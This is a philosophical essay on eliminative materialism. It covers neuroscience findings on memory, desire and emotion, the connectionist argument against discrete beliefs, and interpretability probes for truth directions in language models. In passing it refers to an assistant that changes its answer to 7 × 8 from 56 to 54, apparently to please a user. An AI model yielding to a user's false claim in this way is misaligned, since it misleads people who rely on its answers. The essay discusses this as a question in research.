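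Paul Churchland argued that language is a late and peripheral skill of the brain, which evolved for other purposes, so it would be odd if the basic elements of thought resembled sentences. This reason doesn't apply to a language model, because predicting text is central to what it does. That doesn't show that the model's internal states resemble sentences, and the ones researchers find are lists of numbers.

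On the remaining premise, about the fit with mechanistic accounts, the eliminativist about AI has better access to the evidence. Patricia Churchland notes that neuroscientists have been able to record from thousands of neurons at a time only within the last fifteen years. Interpretability researchers with access to a model can read all its weights and activations, change any of them and run the same text again. If they look for a belief-like state and don't find one, the reason can't be missing data, though it might be that they don't yet understand the data, since a complete list of weights and activations doesn't explain how the model works. The same access would also let them show that a belief-like state exists, so it makes the question easier to settle without favouring either answer.

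One of Churchland's thought experiments describes something similar to a language model. He imagined neuroscientists discovering that cognitive states are "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, and that each sentence a speaker utters is a one-dimensional projection of such a solid, like a shadow on a wall. A language model also turns a state with many dimensions into a string of words. Churchland counted his imagined discovery as a case of elimination, because the real laws would govern the solids and not beliefs. But he allowed that the sentences would carry significant information about the underlying states. If a model's sentences also carry such information about its states, someone could accept everything Churchland describes and still conclude that belief reports are coarse rather than false.

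The argument about models therefore has the same gap as the original one. Even if no belief reduces to a type of activation pattern, it doesn't follow that models have no beliefs. The mechanistic account would also have to explain and predict the assistant's behavior at least as well as the belief explanation does, including when it will say 54 and when it will go back to 56.

In other respects, eliminativism is easier to hold about models than about people. We cannot introspect a model's beliefs, and a model's own reports are weak evidence because it learned to produce such sentences from human text. Lycan's appeal to common sense does not apply either, because he limits it to beliefs that every normal person holds every day, and "the assistant believes that 7 × 8 = 56" is not one of them. The charge of self-refutation also fails, since a person can believe without paradox that models have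 no beliefs. Horgan and Woodward also thought that we should be slow to discard folk psychology because doing so would drastically change how we see ourselves as persons, but discarding it only for chatbots would change that far less.

### Who holds the view

Few philosophers have held eliminativism without reservation, even about humans, and Lycan claims that nobody has. He says that the Churchlands, and Stich "in some moods", endorse it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet, which agrees with the cautious conclusion of the 1981 paper.

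Goedecke lists the view that AI models have no beliefs as one possible position. In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a post republished by Philosophy News, a former doctoral student of his is dismayed that discussions of language models ignore Churchland's work. Listing the view or recommending Churchland is not the same as holding that view.

Many people deny that language models believe anything, but most of them are not eliminativists in the Churchlands' sense. Someone who holds that people have beliefs and chatbots don't is relying on folk psychology, because she accepts the concept of belief and thinks that chatbots fail to satisfy it. If the Churchlands were right that the concept applies to nothing, the lack of beliefs would not distinguish a chatbot from a human being. Paul Churchland expected that people would eventually build real artificial intelligence, but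 he doubted that they would do it by imitating the outward signs of intelligence, which he compared to the alchemists' attempts to make gold.

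## What neuroscience did to folk psychology in humans

Paul Churchland predicted that a completed neuroscience would displace folk psychology, but he set no date. Nobody has a completed neuroscience yet, so forty-five years of research cannot refute his forecast, though they can show which way things have gone. If he was right, neuroscientists should by now have found that some mental terms refer to nothing, as doctors found with "demon", and should be explaining behaviour without them. Instead, they have mostly kept the old words and divided up what the words cover.

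### Memory after H.M.

In 1953 the American surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known in the literature as H.M. The operation controlled the seizures but severely impaired his memory. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) recounts how the psychologist Brenda Milner found that H.M. forgot daily events nearly as fast as they happened, although his intelligence and perception were intact. He could hold a conversation and repeat back six or seven digits. By constant rehearsal he could keep a three-digit number in mind for fifteen minutes, but he forgot the whole episode once his attention shifted.

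Milner then asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror. H.M. learned to do this over ten trials and kept the skill for three days. At the end he did not remember ever having done the task.

Researchers eventually concluded that the brain has several memory systems. Declarative memory, the conscious knowledge of facts and events, depends on the region that Scoville damaged. Other regions support skills, habits and simple conditioning. Churchland could fairly say that nobody would have predicted H.M.'s performance from folk psychology alone.

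Memory research probably vindicated the folk concept of memory only in part. Squire writes that memory turned out not to be a single faculty of the mind, which sounds like a folk category dissolving into several kinds. But he also says declarative memory is what people mean by "memory" in everyday language. If so, the research vindicated the folk concept and added several kinds of learning it had never covered. However, people also say they remember how to ride a bicycle, which is not declarative memory, so that part of the category did split off.

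Declarative memory, the part that stayed together, is also the part closest to belief. According to *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions*, declarative memory gives us a model of the world that is either true or false, whereas a skill or a habit is neither. For example, Anna's memory that it rained on Tuesday could be false, but it makes no sense to call her ability to swim true or false. H.M.'s case also supported William James's 1890 distinction between what is still present to the mind and what a person has to recall after it has left consciousness. H.M. could still hold things in mind, but he could no longer store new memories to recall later.

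### Switching a memory on

An engram is the physical trace a memory leaves in the brain. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, describe how they and their colleagues found part of an engram in mice and activated it with light. They used mice with an added gene that responds to recent activity in a neuron, and a virus that made the active neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the animals' food blocked this labelling, so the researchers could choose when it happened.

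They first put the mice in a chamber, A, and confirmed that shining light into the brain did not make them freeze, a sign of fear. They then took the mice off the drug and gave them electric shocks in a different chamber, B. This labelled the cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while the mice learned to fear B. The researchers put the drug back in the food, returned the mice to A and switched on the light. The mice froze, although they had never been shocked there.

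Three other groups of mice did not freeze under the light. One had been in chamber B without shocks, so activating a memory of a place was not enough to cause freezing. Another had a fluorescent protein in place of the light-sensitive one, which ruled out an effect of the light itself. The third had learned to fear B while the drug blocked labelling, so its labelled cells were those for the harmless chamber A. These mice had a fear memory, but the light activated the cells for chamber A instead of the cells for that memory.

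Researchers have also created a false memory in mice. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), they labelled the cells that were active when mice explored a chamber at 17 days old. At 63 days, they activated those cells while shocking the mice in another chamber. When the mice returned to the first chamber, where they had never been shocked, they froze significantly more.

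Engram research comes as close to a reduction as any work on folk-psychological states, but it doesn't identify a memory with a particular set of cells. *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research* (2020) objects that it is unsurprising if animals repeat a behaviour when the same neurons fire again, and that the meaning of this result is unclear. The cells involved in a spatial memory also change. When researchers follow such a memory in the hippocampus for thirty days, the populations overlap by only about 15 per cent. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022) reports engram cells for one memory in several regions of the brain. These findings fit the view Horgan and Woodward took from Davidson, that each memory is an event or state in the brain but no law links types of memory to types of brain state.

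The experiments do not support elimination. Ramirez and colleagues chose to label the cells that were active while the mouse was learning, and they counted the experiment as a success because the mouse behaved as if it remembered. Without the concept of memory, they would not have known which cells to look for.

### Wanting without liking

In *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), Berridge and Robinson observe that "liked" and "wanted" seem almost interchangeable when we talk about rewards. Their research suggests that liking and wanting depend on different brain circuits.

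Neuroscientists long believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, produced the pleasure of a reward. But *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) recounts that raising dopamine in rats makes them run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it without reliably increasing their signs of pleasure when they taste it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) traces pleasure to a few "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain. Injecting opioids there can double or triple the pleasure reactions, but dopamine never has this effect. Injecting opioids just outside a hotspot makes the rat more eager for the food without increasing its pleasure.

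Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means the dopamine-driven urge, and leaves them off when he means ordinary desire, which has a goal and depends on what someone expects an action to achieve. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. In one experiment, rats learned that a lever signalled a disgustingly salty taste, and it came to repel them. When the researchers induced an appetite for salt, which was new to these rats, the lever immediately attracted them. The rats had no memory of the salt tasting good, so their "wanting" is hard to explain as an expectation of pleasure.

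Doctors came across similar evidence in people by accident. Some newer medicines for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and 15 per cent or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue hobbies. These patients don't seem to enjoy the activities more than before, and the compulsions usually decline when doctors reduce the dose. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) explains addiction similarly. In vulnerable people, drugs make the dopamine system lastingly oversensitive, which amplifies "wanting" but not pleasure.

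Desire is therefore a fair example of kind dissolution, and splitting it has a practical use in psychiatry. Psychiatrists used to describe many patients with schizophrenia as unable to feel pleasure. Berridge cites studies in which such patients rate the taste of ice cream as normally pleasant, although they attach little value to pleasant things in their lives. Some investigators now think these patients have lost motivation but can still feel pleasure.

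But the dissolution is partial. A smoker who says she no longer enjoys cigarettes but still wants them has already drawn the distinction, even if she knows nothing about the circuits. "Wanting" can also take the form of an ordinary desire. When surgeons switched on an electrode in one man's nucleus accumbens, he remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited its cathedral, and planned to do so.

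*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats the separation of wanting from liking as an exception that appears mostly when drugs or disease interfere with dopamine. If that is right, the assumption that people want what they like is similar to many useful scientific rules, which work in normal conditions and fail in some abnormal ones.

### Emotion, concept and pain

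In 1997 Paul Griffiths argued that psychologists should drop the category of emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he divided emotions into three groups: "affect programs", which are fast, automatic responses with an evolutionary basis, such as fear and anger; states that depend more on thought, such as jealousy and shame; and social constructions. He thought it almost certain that very different mechanisms produce these groups, which would make emotion too mixed a category for psychologists to study as a single subject.

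Edouard Machery made a similar case about concepts. Someone's concept of a dog might be a summary of the typical dog, a set of memories of particular dogs, or a rough theory of what makes an animal a dog. Psychologists have evidence for all three. Machery suggested they drop the word "concept" and speak of prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

In 1999, Valerie Hardcastle used stronger language, calling pain a myth. She argued that the neurology of pain is so complex that no single thing in the nervous system matches the folk idea. As the encyclopedia points out, this shows that pain is more complicated than people think, not that it is unreal.

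Dennett had offered a more eliminative argument about pain in 1978. He held that our concept of pain assumes both that people cannot be mistaken about whether they are in pain and that pain is awful by its nature. Yet some patients on morphine report that they are in excruciating pain and that it isn't unpleasant. Either they are mistaken about being in pain, or pain need not be awful. Dennett suggested that the concept may be so defective that it refers to nothing. But one could instead give up one of the assumptions, just as people gave up many false beliefs about light without concluding that light doesn't exist.

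The general objection to these proposals is that a mixed category may still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if variety were enough to disqualify a category, psychologists would also have to drop memory and inference. They have known for decades that memory is mixed, and they still use the word. It is useful because skills, habits and recollections are all ways that past experience changes what an animal does later, and psychologists can ask how each change happens and how long it lasts. Whether "emotion" and "concept" are useful in this way depends on how science should classify things, which philosophers of science also dispute.

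The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux did withdraw a mental term. He became known for mapping what he called the fear system in rats' brains, centred on the amygdala. Berridge reports that LeDoux later called the name a mistake that had caused much confusion, and now writes about threat detection and defensive responses. In LeDoux's view, a mouse that freezes in an engram experiment shows a defensive response, and we have no scientific way to find out whether it is afraid.

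LeDoux stopped using "fear" for rats to protect the ordinary concept, not to eliminate it. He restricts the word to a conscious feeling, which people have and report. Berridge draws on the same research but thinks that emotions can occur without feelings, even in people. In a study he cites, thirsty volunteers saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who saw neutral faces, and those who saw angry faces poured and drank less. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change. Berridge concludes that the volunteers had emotional reactions they did not feel, and he extends the word "fear", in quotation marks, to such processes.

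### Belief and the failure of drive theory

Churchland cared most about belief, where the evidence is less direct. Some of the best comes from research on motivation, where scientists once tried to explain behaviour using very little that resembled belief. Berridge recounts that from about 1900 to the 1970s, most psychologists and neuroscientists who studied reward explained it by "drives". A drive such as hunger was an unpleasant bodily state that pushed an animal to act, and the reward was relief from that state. An eliminativist might have hoped for this kind of explanation, in which a physical need produces behaviour, without any mention of what the animal expects.

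Drive theory failed experimental tests. Dogs that received all their daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Rats did not eat more in a place where they had often been hungry, but a signal for food could make them eat even when they were full. The most damaging results came from electrodes in the hypothalamus. Current from some electrodes made rats eat or drink, and seemed to do so by making them hungrier or thirstier. Drive theory predicted that the rats would hate the current, but they worked eagerly to turn it on.

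Most researchers moved to incentive theories, which hold that hunger makes food more attractive but does little by itself unless the animal perceives food or has learned to expect it. Expectations therefore became more important as the science improved, and researchers began to measure them separately. In an experiment Berridge describes, researchers injected amphetamine to release dopamine in rats' brains. This made the rats work harder for a reward when they heard a sound they had learned to associate with it, but it didn't change their baseline effort, which Berridge attributes to expectations about what their actions would produce.

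A rat's expectation that an action will bring food plays part of the role that folk psychology gives to belief, since it combines with a desire to guide behaviour, but it may not play the rest. Stephen Stich complained in 1983 that describing states by what they are about is vague, and breaks down with very young children and people with severe mental illness. It is also hard to say exactly what proposition a rat believes. At most, one can claim that scientists who explain how animals pursue rewards have built on something like belief rather than replaced it.

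### Explaining behaviour from molecules

The philosopher John Bickle thinks neuroscience has been far more reductive than most philosophers admit. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience*, Bickle (2003) argued that scientists had already reduced memory consolidation, the process that makes a new memory last, to the molecular mechanisms of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons. In *Reducing mind to molecular pathways*, Bickle (2006) described the approach he calls "ruthless reductionism", in which researchers change a molecule inside an animal's neurons and measure the effect on its behaviour. He holds that if the intervention has the expected effect, scientists can explain the behaviour directly from the molecules and the anatomy of the circuits, with no psychological level in between. Bickle (2021) applies the same analysis to a protein that affects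 memory consolidation in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*.

Even if Bickle is right, Churchland's prediction fails for memory, because a reduced state still exists. The explanations may also still depend on psychology. Bickle himself says that the researchers track behaviour with tests that experimental psychologists accept as measures of memory, attention or perception. A change in a mouse's neurons counts as a discovery about memory only because of those tests. Bickle could answer that scientists need the psychological concept to begin the work and can drop it afterwards. If they dropped it, though, they would have an explanation of how long a mouse freezes and could no longer call it an explanation of memory.

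In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and four colleagues accepted that switching neurons on and off can show what causes a behaviour, but denied that this amounts to understanding it. They argued that to understand a behaviour, researchers have to analyse the task and break the behaviour into component processes, and that they should usually do this before looking for the neurons responsible.

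### A microprocessor as a test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and game consoles. The chip reads an instruction from memory, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers) and goes on to the next. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The simulation let Jonas and Kording record every transistor at once and disable any of them. They treated the opening seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

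They began with the equivalent of brain damage, jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checking whether the game still drew its first picture. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one game for another 186. Those 186 perform simple operations, such as addition, that only one game happened to need at that point, but a neuroscientist who found cells like these might conclude that some were specialised for Donkey Kong.

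Recording the chip's activity was no more reliable. Some transistors switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, just as neurons in the visual system respond to features of an image. But none of the five that Jonas and Kording present was directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for detecting which region influences which found some real connections but missed an obvious one. When they compressed the activity of the whole chip into six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but this did not reveal how the chip processes information.

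Jonas and Kording concluded that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain with these methods. They thought the most obvious help would have been better theories, since researchers who know that a processor contains adders can search for them. The lesion experiments would also have been more informative if Jonas and Kording had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, instead of using whole games.

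A brain is not a processor, as they acknowledge, and they applied the methods in a deliberately simple way. The experiment still counts against the idea that recording all the parts is enough to produce an explanation. It gives less support to folk psychology. Their analysis lacked a description in terms of registers and adders, which are mechanisms at a higher level than transistors, and explaining how the processor runs Donkey Kong does not require attributing beliefs to it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), an earlier parable about scientists who study computers with hammers and electrodes, concludes that neuroscience needs a better theory of mechanisms, and an eliminativist could agree with that.

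### Where the argument stands

Paul Churchland still defended the possibility of elimination in 1993, arguing that a folk theory can be false even if people use it for much more than explanation. Patricia Churchland's position was milder by 1994. She pointed out that scientists often rework an old theory's concepts, and may drop only some of them, rather than keep the theory intact or abandon it. "Revisionary materialism" describes this position better than "eliminative materialism" does, and it also fits the record on memory and desire better than the 1981 prediction does.

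Whether that record supports eliminativism depends on what one thinks eliminativists were claiming. By Ramsey's (2021) standard, none of the changes to the categories of emotion, concept or pain is an elimination. On Tümkaya's (2026) broader reading of Quine and Rorty, dividing memory into several systems is a modest success for their programme, though a much weaker result than discovering that there are no memories would have been.

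Some philosophers still argue for elimination, on more general grounds. Alexander Rosenberg, like Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, denies that brain states have content, that is, that they are about anything. He could accept every result of the engram experiments and still say that the labelled cells respond to chamber B without representing it. Other philosophers, such as Nicholas Shea, have developed theories of how brain states could have content without resembling sentences, and the experiments don't show which side is right.

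The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the view that any verdict on folk psychology is premature because it depends on a finished science of the mind. This is a fair reason not to declare the Churchlands refuted, and it applies equally to the claim that neuroscience has already displaced the concept of belief.

Researchers can record all of a language model's activations, whereas neuroscientists have to guess at cells they failed to label. But Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their chip and still found a "Donkey Kong transistor". A probe that detects the user's opinion, or an attention head whose removal changes the answer, could mislead in the same way. Unlike Jonas and Kording, interpretability researchers can choose the input and vary one thing at a time, such as whether the user says that 7 × 8 = 54. The particular findings about humans carry over much less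 well, because declarative memory and dopamine-driven "wanting" belong to animal brains, and a network trained on text need not be divided along the same lines. If the assistant's "wanting to please" turns out to be several things, researchers will have to study the assistant to find out which ones.

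## Whether a neural network stores anything like separate beliefs

Someone who says that an assistant knows that 7 × 8 = 56 seems to single out one item among the many things it knows. Presumably the assistant could forget this product and still know that 7 × 9 = 63. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain no separate items of this sort, and that if human memory works like those networks, people have no beliefs. They were writing about people, but they made their case by training a network and looking for beliefs in it, much as interpretability researchers now do with language models.

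Ramsey and colleagues were writing about connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that explains thinking in terms of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Language models descend from the same idea. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether connectionism was right about people. They argued only that if a certain family of connectionist models is right about human memory, then eliminativism is right about beliefs. They pointed out that an opponent could accept this and conclude that the models must be wrong, because people obviously have beliefs.

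### Propositional modularity

Folk psychology, on their account, makes three assumptions about beliefs and other propositional attitudes. They call the three together propositional modularity:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete: a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay as they are. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
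- Beliefs are semantically interpretable: each is about something, and the generalisations of folk psychology depend on what it is about. People who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- Beliefs are causally active: each can help to produce actions and further beliefs, and can do so on one occasion while lying idle on another.

The assumption about causes is the most demanding. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that he drew this conclusion from one belief, the other, or both, and that there is normally a fact about which he used.

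Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, qualifies the claim that beliefs are discrete by arguing that they come and go in small clusters. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, for example, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. Egan accepts the rest of the definition.

Earlier computer models of memory fitted these assumptions easily. In a "semantic network", each proposition had its own node, linked to nodes for the concepts in it. A programmer could delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and could check whether a search had reached it.

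### A network that knows sixteen things

Ramsey and colleagues built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They wrote each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so that each digit set one input unit. These are some of their codes:

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
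| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | false |

Each hidden unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths of their connections, and then adds a constant called a bias. The total determines how active the unit is. The output unit combines the four hidden activities in the same way, and an output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network's whole memory consists of 68 connection strengths and five biases.

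Backpropagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted these numbers until the network's output was above 0.9 for each of ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. The network also correctly classified some propositions it had not been trained on, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

The network has plainly stored the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of it that stores only this. Each answer draws on many connections, each of which also contributes to many other answers. In a semantic network, one can ask whether the stored proposition "cats have fur" played any part in a judgment about dogs, but Ramsey and colleagues held that this question has no clear meaning for their network.

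They then trained a second network in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". If beliefs were separate items, the second network should contain an extra item. Instead, its numbers differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the fact about fish.

The comparison also raised a problem about laws. In folk psychology, we group together everyone who believes that dogs have fur and generalise about them. Both networks hold this information, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but Ramsey and colleagues thought these networks shared no feature describable in terms of units and connections. If so, a connectionist would have no reason to treat them as a kind.

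Their conclusion applies only to networks that meet three requirements. The network must spread its information widely over its connections, its hidden units must not stand for recognisable things, and its builders must offer it as a theory of thinking rather than of the hardware underneath. Without the last requirement, a defender of belief could give Pylyshyn's reply, that beliefs belong to the mind's program and not to its wiring. Egan sets out the argument in four steps:

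1. The network has no separate, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions.
2. So the representation of an individual proposition plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. Folk psychology says that individual beliefs do play causal roles in particular inferences and actions.
4. So if the best models of human thinking are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

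### Scattered but separable

The move from the first step to the second is the weak point, because something can be spread over a whole network and still act separately from other things spread over the same network. Ramsey and colleagues considered a version of this objection. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody inspecting the memory could find it, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence alone. They conceded that their network might contain such a hidden code, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument. Their only reply was that their critics had given no reason to expect one.

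Forster and Saidel (1994) responded to the challenge in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*. They attributed to Ramsey and colleagues the idea that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. They presented a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread out.

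One can see how this is possible from a made-up memory with four weights, which stores two associations:

W = [4, −2; 3, 1]

The semicolon separates the rows. When the memory receives the cue (1, 1), it multiplies the cue by the weights and returns (2, 4). For the cue (1, −1), it returns (6, 2). No weight belongs to one association alone, but the grid is the sum of two others:

[4, −2; 3, 1] = [1, 1; 2, 2] + [3, −3; 1, −1]

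The left-hand grid in the sum produces the answer to (1, 1) and returns zeros for (1, −1), and the right-hand grid does the reverse. Subtracting the right-hand grid changes all four weights but erases only the association with (1, −1), leaving the other intact. When the cue is (1, 1), the association with (1, −1) contributes nothing to the answer, even though every weight that encodes it is in use.

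The two grids summed in such a memory are not an arbitrary way to divide its weights. They are fixed by what the memory does with each cue, and removing one has a definite effect. This is a reply to the eliminativist objection that the grids are separate but the weights are not, so whatever is separate is not really distributed. A better objection is that the example is too easy, because it has no hidden units and its two cues are at right angles. If the cues overlapped, erasing one association would disturb the other. The example disproves the general claim that scattered information can't act separately, but only experiments can show whether a particular trained network keeps its information separable.

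Egan thinks the argument would fail even if no such analysis succeeded. Geneticists correctly say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a separate cause in psychology without being a separate item in the theory of networks. This is a good reply to someone who expects the categories at every level of science to match. But it doesn't explain how anyone could show that a network had one belief and lacked another if nothing in the network's workings distinguished the two.

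Critics suggested two other places to look for beliefs. One was the pattern of activity in the hidden units. Each proposition produces its own pattern. "Dogs have fur", for example, produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in the four hidden units of the first network. Ramsey and colleagues replied that standing beliefs last even when nobody is using them, but the network shows a pattern only while processing the matching input, and only one pattern at a time.

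The other suggestion was that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern when prompted. Dispositions last, but Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one to be active while another was inactive, which is what the Clouseau case requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey went further in 2007 and argued that networks of this kind contain no inner representations.

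### What common sense is committed to

Other critics accepted Ramsey and colleagues' description of the network but not their description of folk psychology. According to the encyclopedia, Dennett and John Heil both replied that folk psychology does not require nearly as much explicit, separate structure as Ramsey and colleagues assumed. If so, a network without such structure does not threaten it.

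The University of Hong Kong's *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of course notes, gives the example of John, who believes that sheep are not ants and do not dissolve in water. He has never considered either question, so it would be odd to look for these beliefs as items in his head. Dennett distinguishes such beliefs from "opinions", which a person has put into words and which may well have some explicit form in the head. He also distinguishes folk craft, the practice of predicting people, from folk science, the theory he calls "the ideology about the craft". The theory could be false even if the craft went on working.

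This reply is convincing for background beliefs such as John's, but less so for the Clouseau case. People often ask what someone's real reason was, and they expect an answer even when several reasons would have led to the same act. A court may need to know whether an employer dismissed a worker for being late or for joining a union, when the employer knew about both. In such cases people seem to mean that one particular belief caused the act. Dennett can say that such beliefs are opinions, but then folk psychology does assume that at least some of the states that matter most are separate causes.

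Egan takes a position between the two sides. She accepts that folk psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour and that it treats those causes as separate, but she argues that the theory makes no claim about how a brain or a machine realises them.

As with Lewis's test, how close a match "belief" requires is partly a matter of judgment, and Ramsey and colleagues admit this. They quote Lycan, who would give up large parts of the ordinary theory of belief and still say that beliefs exist. They answer that, on a view this liberal, chemists should have concluded that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. They may be right about phlogiston, but a network that keeps most of what it has learned in separable form would match belief much more closely than oxygen matched phlogiston.

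### From a toy network to a language model

Dennett, among others, objected to the 1990 argument because he doubted that a network that could learn twenty propositions could ever learn hundreds of thousands. Others objected that people can learn a fact by hearing it once, while the network had to be retrained from the start. Neither objection holds for language models, which answer questions on a very wide range of subjects and can use a fact that a user has just typed without any change to their weights.

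The requirement that the network be a theory of thinking also causes less trouble for language models, because the network is itself the thing whose beliefs are in question. In 1990, one had to ask whether the network was a good model of a person. A language model's beliefs could still exist at a higher level than its weights, but researchers can look for that level directly.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains why one should look inside a model. Economists can learn what a person believes by offering bets, since someone who prefers a dollar if P to a dollar if Q presumably thinks P is more likely. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. Researchers can instead examine its activations, to which they have full access.

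They also answer the claim that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word. That claim confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection favored our ancestors for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, yet people track the truth in many matters. Keeping track of which statements are true might likewise help a network predict text.

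What they propose to look for is an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, and that the model uses in working out what to write. They set four conditions that such a representation should meet:

- Accuracy: the tag separates true statements from false ones, at least on subjects where the model could be expected to know.
- Coherence: the tags fit together logically, so that a sentence and its negation do not both count as true.
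- Uniformity: the same way of reading the tag works across subjects, for instance in geography as well as arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the tag when it produces its output.

A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. If nothing in a model came close, they would see little use in saying the model has beliefs. But they grant that many theories of belief do not require an inner tag, so failing to find one would not refute a view like Dennett's.

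Their conditions overlap only partly with propositional modularity. Accuracy and coherence concern the content of the representation, and use concerns its causal role. None of the four conditions requires the model to store its beliefs as separate items. A single mechanism that labelled any sentence it was given could meet all of them.

### A direction for truth

The usual way to look for the tag is to record a model's activations at the end of many true and false sentences, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), and their probes classified between 71 and 83 per cent of sentences correctly, depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that probes of this kind, trained on plain statements, failed on the same statements with "not" added. A probe that classifies "Paris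 is in France" as true should classify "Paris is not in France" as false, so whatever these probes had found lacked coherence.

In the same period, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a simpler and more promising structure in Meta's Llama-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used short, unambiguous statements about, for example, which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. They averaged the model's activations separately for true and false statements, and took the line from one average to the other as a direction for truth. A direction found with statements about one subject often separated true from false statements about another, which is evidence of uniformity. They also pushed activations along the direction while the model was judging a statement, and could make it treat false statements as true and vice versa. This is evidence that the model uses the direction,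 which a probe alone cannot provide.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained why negation had caused trouble. In *Truth is Universal*, they found that true and false statements separate along two directions rather than one:

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

A statement's activation can be written as a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P, where μ is the average activation for its topic. The number τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction that works the same way for plain and negated statements, while t_P is a truth direction that reverses when the statement contains a "not". A classifier using this structure told true from false factual statements with about 94 per cent accuracy.

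The formula shows exactly how a probe can go wrong. For plain statements, the difference between true and false lies along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on those will learn this sum. For negated statements, the difference lies along t_G − t_P. If the two vectors are at right angles, the probe's score separates true from false negated statements in proportion to

|t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe still works on negations, though less well, when t_G is longer than t_P, but if t_P is longer, it classifies true negations as false and false ones as true. For example, it would classify "7 × 8 is not 54" as false because it had learned to classify "7 × 8 is 54" as false.

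*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this reversal in a model's early layers. It measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. Probes trained on the simplest factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on the negated versions. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified negated statements well.

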